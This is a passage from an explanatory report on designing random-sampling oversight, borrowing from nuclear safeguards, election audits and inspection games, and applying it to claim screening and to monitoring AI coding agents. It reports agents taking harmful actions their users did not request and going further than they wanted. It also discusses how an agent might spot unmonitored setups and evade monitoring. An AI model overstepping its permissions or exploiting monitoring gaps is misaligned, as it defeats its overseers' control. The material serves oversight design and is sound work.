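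In small strata, rounding can leave a sampling plan short of its detection goal. Krieger and colleagues describe a pond with two kinds of assembly where the plan for each kind met a 90% goal on its own, but a diverter who took 2 kg from one kind and 6 kg from the other had only an 88% chance of being detected. Adding 14 checks to the original 228 raised the chance to at least 90% for every split they had listed, though a finer list still included one at 89.8%.

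### Applying the method to passed cases

A screening office has no physical constant like the amount of plutonium in a bomb, so it must decide for itself how much harm it cannot afford to overlook, and over what period. In the running example, suppose it wants to notice if all 500 of the week's violators have learned to get past the screener. The significant quantity is then 500 violations among 98,400 passed cases. With *D* = 500 and *β* = 0.1, the formula gives

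98,400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/500)) = 452.1

so the office needs 453 random draws for 90% detection. The 400 it has give 87%.

| Violations among passed cases (*D*) | Chance that 400 draws find at least one | Draws needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% | 88,560 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20,239 |
| 100 | 33% | 2,240 |
| 500 | 87% | 453 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 227 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they miss some, the number of draws must rise roughly in proportion. The section on human reviewers covers this adjustment.

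If some cases can do more harm than others, the office should set the goal in units of harm and group cases into strata by the most harm each can do. Suppose the 4,000 largest passed claims pay up to 10,000 euros each, the other 94,400 pay up to 1,000 each, and the office wants to detect 500,000 euros of false claims in a week. Fifty false large claims or 500 false small ones could add up to that amount. For 90% detection, the formula gives 181 draws from the large claims and 434 from the small ones, a total of 615.

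With only 400 draws, the office can take 119 from the large claims and 281 from the small ones, and detect either kind of campaign about 77% of the time. Without strata, it would find at least one of 50 large false claims only 18% of the time. Dividing by the maximum payment instead of the average also avoids the problem of unequal items, because no false claim can do more harm than the office assumed.

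Payment size is a good basis for strata because subjects cannot claim less and keep the same gain. If strata were instead based on a category that subjects choose on a form, they could choose the one with the fewest draws. For an AI agent, the office could base strata on the systems and data that a command can reach, rather than on the agent's description of the command's purpose.

The office can also mix quick and thorough reviews, as inspectors do. Suppose a quick review detects a claim that is entirely false but misses one overstated by less than a fifth. A subject who stays below that limit needs 2,500 overstated claims to do as much harm as 500 false ones. The formula then gives 91 draws, so at least 91 of the 453 reviews should be thorough enough to detect a small overstatement.

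Spreading violations over time does not reduce the overall chance of detection if the random review rate stays the same. A subject who commits 50 violations a week for ten weeks still faces an 87% chance that the office draws at least one. But the first find may come late. On average, a subject would commit 246 violations by the time the office draws one, counting the one drawn. An office that has to stop the harm sooner needs a higher review rate, and its reviewers have to look promptly at the cases drawn.

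### What the guarantee covers

The 90% figure means that the random draws will include at least one violation nine times out of ten if the passed cases contain 500 or more. An office that finds no violations in its draws has good evidence against a campaign of that size but little evidence against a smaller one. Estimating how many violations the screener misses takes a different calculation, which a later section describes.

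Detecting a campaign also does not stop it. With 453 draws and 500 violations, reviewers can expect to find only two or three of them. In a nuclear inspection, one missing item is enough to raise the alarm, because the state has declared that every item is there. A screening office, however, usually has some undetected violations even without a campaign. In an ordinary week, when 100 violations pass the screener, 453 draws will find at least one about 37% of the time, so a single find does not show that a campaign is under way.

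The office could wait for two finds in the same week before raising an alarm. Ordinary weeks would then trigger an alarm only 8% of the time, but the chance of noticing 500 violations would fall from 90% to 67%. Getting back to 90% would take about 765 draws.

Deterrence depends on who commits the violations. If one firm files all 500 and would lose nine times its total gain when one is found, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The current chance is 87%, and with only 26 violations it would still be about 10%. If 500 people each file one false claim, each faces a 0.41% chance of detection and has no reason to care that the office will probably catch somebody.

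### Assumptions that fail easily

The guarantee is weakest where the office has misjudged how much harm a case can do. In the example with two strata, suppose a software fault lets someone collect 50,000 euros on a claim that the office has put in the 1,000-euro stratum. Ten such claims would take 500,000 euros, and there is only a 3% chance that the 281 draws from that stratum include one of them. The payment system therefore needs to enforce a limit for each stratum, and the office should recheck the limits whenever the system changes.

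A subject can also split violations across many identities. If the office samples from all cases together, this does not change the chance of drawing a violation, but a reviewer who finds one false claim may close only the account that filed it and leave the other 499 open. To find the others, the office has to look for cases with the same bank account, device or preparer. Splitting is even more effective if the office samples by subject and exempts small or new accounts, because each identity can then stay small enough never to be drawn.

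The formula also applies only to cases on the list the office samples from. In the 1990s the IAEA changed its approach after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations in some states. Measuring more of the declared items would not have revealed them. A screening office has the same problem if payments can go through a second system, or if an AI agent can run commands that the log does not record.

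A good forgery can pass the check. Krieger and colleagues leave out the case where a diverter replaces missing pins with dummies that give a similar signal. Forged invoices could likewise fool a reviewer who looks only at the documents in a claim. Finally, the subject must be unable to predict or influence the draw, which is why the IAEA uses short-notice inspections and advance declarations, discussed in the next section.

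### Acts that must not happen even once

Random sampling offers little protection against a single catastrophic act. When only one case is bad (*D* = 1), the detection probability equals the share of cases reviewed, so 90% detection requires reviewing 90% of the cases.

Huber (2026) faces this problem in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, which proposes searching satellites for hidden nuclear weapons. Inspector spacecraft would aim a beam of photons at each satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would emit in response. The test detects a warhead only 90% of the time, so a 90% chance of finding one warhead among 7,852 Starlink satellites requires inspecting all of them. Inspecting a random tenth of the fleet would need far fewer inspector spacecraft and would give a 37% chance of finding at least one warhead if there were five, but only a 9% chance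 if there were only one.

An office can review every dangerous case if it can confine those cases to a small stratum. Suppose 200 of the passed cases each week could cause irreversible damage. Reviewing all of them would leave 200 random draws for the other 98,200 cases, and would lower the chance of noticing a 500-violation campaign among those others from 87% to 64%. That may be worthwhile, but only if reviewers see the 200 cases before they take effect.

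If the office has too many dangerous cases to review, or no time to review them, it has to make the dangerous act impossible. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above a fixed limit, and an operator can withhold the permission an AI agent would need to delete backups.

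## Drawing cases so that nobody can foresee or steer the choice

The sample sizes in the last section assume that the draw is as likely to land on a violation as on any other passed case. That stops being true if a subject can work out which cases will come up, or if someone in the office can repeat the draw until it gives a convenient result. The office can rule out both by working in a fixed order:

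1. Subjects file their records and the office fixes the list of passed cases, so that nobody can change either later without leaving a trace.
2. A source that neither the subjects nor the screener controls produces a random number.
3. A published rule turns the number and the list into a set of cases for review.
4. An outsider later repeats the calculation and checks that the office reviewed those cases.

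The office can easily show that it fixed its list of cases before the draw by publishing a hash of the list. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different string. The office can publish the hash on Friday, draw on Saturday and show the list to an auditor months later. If the auditor calculates the same hash, the list is the one that existed on Friday.

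### What goes wrong in another order

If the office publishes its random number on Monday and applies the rule to claims that arrive during the week, a subject can run the calculation on a draft claim before filing it. With a random review rate of 0.41%, the first draft is nearly always safe, and if it isn't, changing a comma gives a new result. The detection floor falls to zero for anyone who does this. The office could keep the number secret until the weekend, but it would have to trust everyone who can see it.

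If a reviewer asks for receipts only after drawing a claim, the claimant has several days to forge them. The office can instead ask all claimants to upload receipts when they file, or only hashes of them where a full upload would be too intrusive. Claimants can still forge receipts, but they have to do it for every false claim instead of only the few that are drawn.

An insider who controls the random number can do as much damage as a subject who foresees it. Suppose a manager wants the screener to look good, and there are 500 violations among the passed cases. A single random draw of 400 cases misses all of them 13% of the time. If the manager secretly draws five times, the chance of at least one clean sample rises to 50%, and the manager can report only that one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give a similar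 example with 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. Five hidden attempts raise the chance of a clean sample from 35% to 88%.

One proposed protocol prevents the data holder from foreseeing or steering the sample. The data holder sends hashes of all its records to several independent servers, which sign receipts. The sample depends on the hashes and on a random number from a public network that issues a new one every three seconds. The protocol uses a number issued after the servers register the hashes. Each audit also has a name agreed in advance, and an honest server accepts only one set of hashes under that name.

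A data holder who dislikes the result might still blame a server for not responding and start again under another name. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly what they registered. If they have an entry that the data holder can't complete, the audit fails, even if a technical fault was the cause. The selection is sound as long as the random network is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest. Computing time is not an obstacle, since committing to 100,000 items, as many as the office receives in a week, took a fifth of a second in Karamuk and colleagues' tests.

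### Mailbox declarations and short-notice inspections

Nuclear inspectors need the operator to let them in, so they can rarely arrive without warning. Slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quote the standard safeguards agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for others. An operator could use that time to correct its records or move material.

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, describe a way to make inspections unpredictable at uranium enrichment plants. Each day the operator enters the details of its uranium cylinders into a tamper-resistant computer (the "mailbox") without knowing whether an inspector will come. The operator agrees to keep each cylinder on site for a set time. Inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice, open the mailbox and check that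 day's entries against the cylinders. Fuel-fabrication plants had already used mailboxes for two decades, and Boyer and colleagues proposed extending their use to detect undeclared enrichment.

The holding time is necessary because inspectors can't weigh a cylinder that has left. The operator would have to hold cylinders for 32 days with six inspections a year, or 11 days with 18. Operators dislike long holds and the IAEA dislikes extra trips, so Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 inspections a year.

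They also calculate how many random visits it takes to catch an operator who secretly enriches extra uranium. In their example, the operator uses hidden capacity equal to a fifth of the plant's and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity. The operator avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, whose date is known, which leaves 351 days. The chance that at least one of *r* random inspections falls during the 19 days is

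1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*

which reaches 50% with 13 inspections. An operator working at half that speed would need about 37 days, and seven inspections would be enough.

The operator could still disconnect an undeclared cylinder after an inspection is announced and before the inspector reaches the right part of the plant. Boyer and colleagues propose monitoring this interval with cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announces the visit.

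In a screening office, the holding time is the delay before the office pays a claim, or how long claimants must keep their evidence after payment. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a mailbox is a log that records each command before it runs and that the agent cannot edit. Reviewers may also need a copy of the files the command changed, because a log entry does not always show what a command did.

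### Dice rolls and election audits

US election officials follow the same order in public. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw a random sample of paper ballots and use it to test whether the machines named the right winner. Texas began its first mandatory audit of this kind in November 2026, and 16 states already used such audits, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

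*Rule 25. Post-election audit* (Colorado Secretary of State, 2024) requires counties with suitable machines to upload a record of how the machines read every ballot, along with the record's hash, by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. The state publishes the number immediately, feeds it into a published random-number program and posts the list of selected ballots the same day. For the 2024 primary, the Colorado Secretary of State (2024) released all 20 rolls and a link to the software's code, so anyone could repeat the selection. Georgia also used dice in November 2026, but randomly chosen state employees rolled them (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026).

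The three days between the upload and the dice roll are essential. *MERGE* (2024), a paper on voting at remote locations, warns that an audit may not limit the risk if officials draw the sample before committing to the vote records. Someone who knew which ballots would be drawn could leave the records for those ballots accurate and alter others.

The audit guarantees that if the reported winner did not win, the result has at most a set probability, called the risk limit, of being allowed to stand. Colorado caps the limit at 5% for statewide races when auditors compare ballots with machine records. The chance that a result that passes is wrong is a different probability, which also depends on how often machines name the wrong winner in the first place. The guarantee holds only if officials draw more ballots when the first sample does not provide strong enough evidence and, if necessary, count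 them all by hand.

The arithmetic is close to that of nuclear safeguards. Suppose a state counts 1.7 million ballots, about as many as Connecticut did in 2024, and the reported winner leads by 1%, or 17,000 votes. Misreading one ballot can shift the lead by two votes, so a wrong outcome requires at least 8,500 misread ballots. With *D* at 8,500 and *β* at 5%, the formula from the last section gives a sample of about 600, which is enough only if every sampled ballot matches its record. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1,200 for such an audit.

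Fuller and colleagues stress that the guarantee also depends on an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, made without trusting the voting machines. Errors in the batch sizes about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit. Cases missing from a screening office's list create the same risk. Karamuk and colleagues state that their protocol cannot detect missing records, since it proves only that the sample was drawn fairly from the records the data holder committed to. The office therefore needs a count from another source, such as the bank's record of payments made. Colorado counties make the equivalent check by confirming that the number of vote records equals the number of ballot cards on a list kept independently of the voting system.

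A screening office can't copy the full hand count, because reading one week's cases would take its reviewers almost a year. But it can decide in advance how many more cases to draw if the first sample turns up violations.

### Keeping an inspection in reserve

An inspector with a few visits to spread over many weeks faces a different problem, because the subject can count the visits and see when they have run out. Dresher analysed this problem in a 1962 arms control study for the RAND Corporation. Von Stengel generalises Dresher's game to subjects who may violate several times for different rewards.

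Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two weeks, and a subject wants to commit one violation in that time. As in the running example, the subject gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 9 if the inspector is there that week. The inspector inspects in the first week with probability *p*, and otherwise saves the inspection for the second.

A subject who violates in the first week gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 9 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 10*p*. If the subject waits and the inspector comes in the first week, the subject can violate safely in the second and gain 1. If the inspector doesn't come in the first week, he is sure to come in the second, so the subject complies and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth *p* on average.

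| Chance of inspecting in the first week | Violating in the first week is worth | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1/2 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −9 | 1 |

The subject will choose whichever option is worth more, so the inspector should make the two equal. Setting 1 − 10*p* = *p* gives *p* = 1/11, which leaves the subject with an average gain of 1/11. Tossing a coin would leave the subject with an average gain of 0.5, more than five times as much. If the loss were only as large as the gain, the inspector should come in the first week with probability 1/3.

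The inspector holds back because an inspection deters only while it might still come. The same pattern holds over longer periods. If *b* is the loss divided by the gain, an inspector with one visit and *n* weeks should choose each of the first *n* − 1 weeks with probability 1/(*n* + *b*) and the last with probability (1 + *b*)/(*n* + *b*). With four weeks and *b* = 9, the probability of choosing the last week is 10/13.

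When the inspector commits to these probabilities in advance, subjects in von Stengel's model comply as long as any inspections remain and violate freely after that. If the loss from getting caught is proportional to what the violation would have gained, the best probabilities depend only on how many weeks and inspections are left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations have already succeeded. This helps in practice, because an inspector rarely learns what happened in weeks without a visit.

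A screening office creates the same problem if reviewers work through a monthly quota of random draws and subjects can tell when it is used up. The office can instead draw once, after all the month's cases are on the list. Or it can give each passed case an independent 0.41% chance of review, so that the last case of the month is as likely to be reviewed as the first, and a subject whose case was drawn yesterday is just as likely to have another drawn today. The number of reviews then varies, usually between about 360 and 440 a week, so the office has to keep some reviewers' time free for the busier weeks.

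### Should the office publish its review rate?

None of these methods requires keeping the review rate secret. Election officials publish everything about the draw except the random number, which has not been generated yet. Publishing the rate helps the office commit to it and lets outsiders check that the office follows it.

Keeping the review rate secret can help because some subjects overestimate it. Someone who is deterred by a 10% chance of review will comply if they believe the chance is 20%, and may stop complying on learning that it is 0.41%. Not knowing the odds may also deter people who dislike uncertainty. But secrecy becomes less effective as subjects gain experience. If the true detection probability were 10%, a subject would get away with 30 violations in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 successes are strong evidence of a lower rate. Secrecy therefore works best against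 people who violate only once or twice and don't share their experiences with each other.

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains when to reveal where checks will happen. If there are too few police for secret patrols across the whole road network to deter anyone, they should announce which stretches they will watch, since drivers will at least slow down there. If there are enough police to deter speeding everywhere, an announcement only tells drivers where it is safe to speed. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, by Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2010), shows that it can be best for police to pick a group or period at random for intense, publicised checks. Belgian police data on speeding support the theory.

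The running example is well below Lazear's dividing line, but the office can reach the 10% threshold by concentrating its 400 random draws on 4,000 cases. It could choose a different group of about that size at random each week and announce it before the group files. The announcement creates the deterrent, because without it every subject still faces an average chance of 0.41%. It also lets subjects wait until the following week, so a crackdown suits filings with a deadline better than claims that people can make at any time. The office should keep some draws for everyone outside the group.

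The same dispute arose over AI agents after OpenAI disclosed that an automated monitor covers 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. In the public discussion, one commenter worried that the figure could help future models that know about the monitoring, can plan over long periods and want to evade it. But the commenter conceded that a capable model might assume it was always monitored anyway. A researcher working on the monitoring replied that other AI companies seemed to be doing less, and that making monitoring an industry norm was more important.

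The researcher's position is the stronger one when the figure is as high as 99.9%, because a model then has little reason to take a chance. Revealing where the remaining 0.1% lies is more sensitive. OpenAI has said that it comes mainly from custom-built or local setups, so the gap is not random, and an agent that recognised such a setup could infer that nobody was watching. An office that publishes its review rate should close any fixed gaps in its coverage before describing them. The 99.9% is also the share that monitoring software checks, and human reviewers see only what that software escalates. The figure therefore corresponds to the share of cases the screener scores, not to the random review rate.

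### When a review exposes an informant

Some reviews begin with a tip-off, and the subject may be able to tell. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee has reported it, knows that a report always leads to a review, and is confident that the screener will not flag its case. If random draws would select its case only 0.41% of the time, a review raises the firm's estimate of the chance that an employee reported it from 1% to 71%. If the random review rate were 10%, the estimate would rise to only about 9%.

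In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) study an auditor who receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses one organisation to audit. They assume that the organisation knows the auditor's method and sees every audit. They call for a limit, *δ*, on how much any one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. When *δ* is 0.1, seeing the audits adds at most 5 percentage points to an organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists.

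An auditor can stay within the limit by choosing at random some of the time and otherwise auditing the organisation with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this can do very little better than ignoring the reports. With ten organisations and *δ* at 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time. The most-reported organisation then gets the audit no more than 20% of the time, compared with 10% under purely random auditing, even if it has a hundred reports and the others have none.

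Adding noise to the report counts works better. The auditor adds a random amount to each organisation's count, audits the organisation with the highest noisy total and resets its count to zero. A single report hardly affects the result, but many reports together outweigh the noise. For a single decision with ten organisations and *δ* at 0.1, Richter and Kusner's formula implies that an organisation with 20 more reports than any other is audited more than 99% of the time. The noise has to grow with the number of decisions, but only slowly.

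The method protects each report separately, so the limit is five times weaker for someone who files five. It also assumes that the auditor keeps the reports confidential, and Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations. It offers little help when a single employee reports something serious that nobody else has seen, because hiding one report from the organisation also prevents the auditor from acting on it reliably.

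Publishing the random draw can make the problem worse, because a reviewed subject whose case was not drawn will know that a flag or a tip-off led to the review. An office that accepts tip-offs should therefore let an independent auditor check the draw in confidence, and should not tell subjects why it chose their cases.

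## Getting reliable judgements from human reviewers

A fair draw can put a violation in front of a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. The running example has mostly used a recognition rate, *d*, of 1, but real reviewers miss some violations.

Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the violations they open. The detection floor falls from 0.41% to 0.28%. A campaign of *D* violations among *N* passed cases escapes *n* random draws with a probability of about

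(1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)^*D*

so the office has to divide the sample size from the safeguards formula by *d*. For a campaign of 500 violations, this gives:

| Recognition rate | Chance that 400 draws expose the campaign | Draws needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 453 |
| 90% | 84% | 503 |
| 70% | 76% | 646 |
| 50% | 64% | 905 |

The screener flags 400 violations a week and misses 100. Reviewers who recognise 70% of the flagged violations clear the other 120 by mistake. That is more than the screener misses, so training reviewers could be worth more to this office than buying a better screener.

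The formula assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. If a forged invoice is good enough to fool any reviewer, *d* is close to zero for that violation, and extra draws barely help. The office therefore needs to know the recognition rate for each important kind of violation as well as the average.

### People and a classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People may read a plan more closely than a single command, or plans may contain more to object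 to.

To measure directly how well people recognize dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

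The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

If the office's reviewers recognized only 13.6% of the violations they saw, its 400 random draws would expose a campaign of 500 violations only 24% of the time. Reaching 90% would take 3,325 draws, more than the office's entire weekly capacity. At a recognition rate of 5%, the detection probability would stay below the 10% deterrence threshold even if the office reviewed every case.

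The testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed. They caught six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Six is a small number, but the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. This gap matters for random draws because they consist entirely of cases the screener passed.

Professional reviewers would probably do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own code and had other work to finish. The study also used everyday prompts, where danger is rare, rather than cases flagged by a screener. In the running example, violations are common among the flagged cases, which gives reviewers a reason to look closely. They are rare in the random draws, which are more like the study's prompts. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster.

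Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had marked for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

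The classifier also does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

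### When auto mode returns control to a person

Auto mode began as a research preview for one subscription plan. It is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Scripted runs normally start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

The classifier does not check most file reads, most edits inside the project folder, or commands that match a narrow rule the user has already approved. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets a prompt. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on working.

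Users can also list commands that must always prompt them. Seeing fewer prompts should weaken the habit of clicking "approve", but none of these rules sends users a random sample of the actions that the classifier passes. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Why reviewers miss rare violations

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that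 even trained radiologists and airport security officers show it.

A reviewer can miss a rare target by not looking long enough or by seeing it and deciding it is harmless. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects before they give up, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also demand more evidence before they report a target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect on reluctance may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign that journals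 favoured striking results. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than violations appear in the office's random draws.

If the effect were as large as in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer who saw only randomly sampled cases might recognise 70% of violations, while one who saw flagged cases might recognise over 90%.

### Hiding where a case came from

The office can reduce this problem by shuffling the random draws into the same queue as the flagged cases. The combined queue has 2,000 cases a week with about 400 violations, so every reviewer sees a violation in about one case in five.

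Reviewers should not know whether the screener flagged a case or the office drew it at random. A reviewer who knows a case was drawn at random will expect it to be clean, and one who knows the screener flagged it may be too quick to find fault. To hide a case's origin, the office can remove the score, use the same form and time allowance for every case, and record the origin separately. This advice is an inference from the search experiments, which varied how common targets were but did not vary what people knew about a case's origin.

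Hiding the screener's findings has a drawback, since they can help a reviewer see where to look. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists used the software's marks and found more cancers. A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers record a first judgement, then show them the screener's reasons and let them revise it. The office should keep both judgements and use the first to calculate *d* for the random draws.

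Mixing the queues works only while the flagged cases contain violations. If all 500 violators learn to avoid the screener, the combined queue will contain about two violations in 2,000 cases. Reviewers will gradually come to expect clean cases, and the recognition rate will fall just when the office depends on the random draws.

### Adding known violations to the queue

Airports use threat image projection so that screening officers regularly see rare targets. Software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), many countries require this, and officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

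Airports mainly use these tests to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues investigated whether the tests also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback raised the share of real targets the students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit did not extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every test contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other one. In a third experiment, students found 75.6% of targets with the tests and 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that they did not examine more items with the tests, but looked first at items that resembled the letter that appeared most often in them. This may explain why the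 benefit was limited to that letter.

If an office seeds its queue with crude forgeries, its reviewers will get better at spotting that kind of forgery. The office should instead base its test cases on violations that the screener passes, such as those found in earlier random draws, and vary them as subjects change their methods. Staff can also write new test cases by trying to get past the screener. The office must make sure that no test case leads to a real payment or runs a real command.

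Suppose the office replaces 100 of its 400 random draws with test violations. If all real violators have learned to avoid the screener, the tests raise the share of violations in the queue from 0.1% to about 5%. But with only 300 random draws, the recognition rate would have to rise from 70% to 93% to keep the same chance of exposing a campaign. The larger benefit may be among flagged cases, where reviewers find another 20 violations a week for each increase of five percentage points in *d*.

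The tests also measure *d*, the rate at which reviewers recognise violations. If they recognise 70 of the 100 test violations, the true rate for violations of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. After four weeks of the same results, the range narrows to between 65% and 74%. A cautious office should plan for 65%, which means it needs 696 random draws to have a 90% chance of detecting a campaign of 500 violations.

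Test claims only work if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. If test claims always arrive on Tuesday or share an unusual file name, reviewers may notice, and the office would then be measuring how well they spot tests.

Feedback on real cases can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that a target was absent. The office can tell reviewers at once how they did on a test violation, but should give results for ordinary cases only in occasional summaries. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count milder cases as violations. The office should therefore also include some known clean cases to measure how often reviewers accuse honest subjects.

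Every test case also needs an agreed answer, which is hard to get when the rules are vague. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. If an office's own reviewers disagree this much, the office should clarify the rules before it counts anyone's judgement as a mistake.

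### Other remedies, and second readings

Few other remedies have worked. Wolfe and co-authors tried seven, including making people respond more slowly, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. These bursts also caused more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either.

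Having two people search has had mixed results in reducing the low-prevalence effect, but a second reviewer can still find violations that the first missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Second readings are most useful for flagged cases. If reviewers recognize 70% of violations, the first reviewers clear 1,320 flagged cases a week, 120 of which are violations. Second reviewers whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewers' will find about six violations in every 100 of these cleared cases they reread.

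For random draws, it is better to review more cases once than fewer cases twice. Two independent reviewers together recognise 91% of violations, but 400 reviews then cover only 200 cases. The chance of exposing a campaign of 500 violations would be 60%, compared with 76% if the 400 reviews covered 400 cases.

### Matching cases to reviewers

Reviewers differ in skill and have limited time, so it also matters who reviews what. Computer scientists study this as "learning to defer", in which software decides whether to handle a case itself or pass it to a person. Early methods sent each case to whoever was most likely to get it right, so a reviewer who was best at everything would get all the work.

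*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to reviewers within each reviewer's capacity. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. A separate program then assigns all the cases together to minimise the expected cost of mistakes. The method can weight a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm, and it can learn from records in which only one reviewer judged each case, as in most offices.

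Suppose Ana judges 90% of invoices and 80% of identity documents correctly, while Ben judges 85% of invoices and 50% of identity documents correctly. The office has 100 of each, and each reviewer can take 100 cases. Ana is better at both, but she should take the identity documents and leave the invoices to Ben. They would then get 165 cases right, compared with 140 if they swapped.

In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, DeCCaF treats a reviewer's accuracy as constant up to the capacity limit, although people tire before then. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50.

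The FALCON method tracks how many cases a person has already handled. It assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls towards a minimum. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. FALCON learns to save a person's attention for difficult cases, and may leave even a difficult case to the AI once the person is tired. It outperformed earlier methods on four sets of images, but the people in these tests were simulated.

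Neither method accounts for subjects who act strategically. If software takes over difficult cases late in the day, a subject who discovers this can avoid human review by filing late. The office can use these methods to assign flagged cases, but it should protect the randomly drawn cases by assigning them to reviewers at random and at all hours.

### How many cases are too many?

Turan simulates a reviewer who gets tired while checking an AI agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of recognising a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan applies this to the same 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and varies how many the software sends to the reviewer.

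| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
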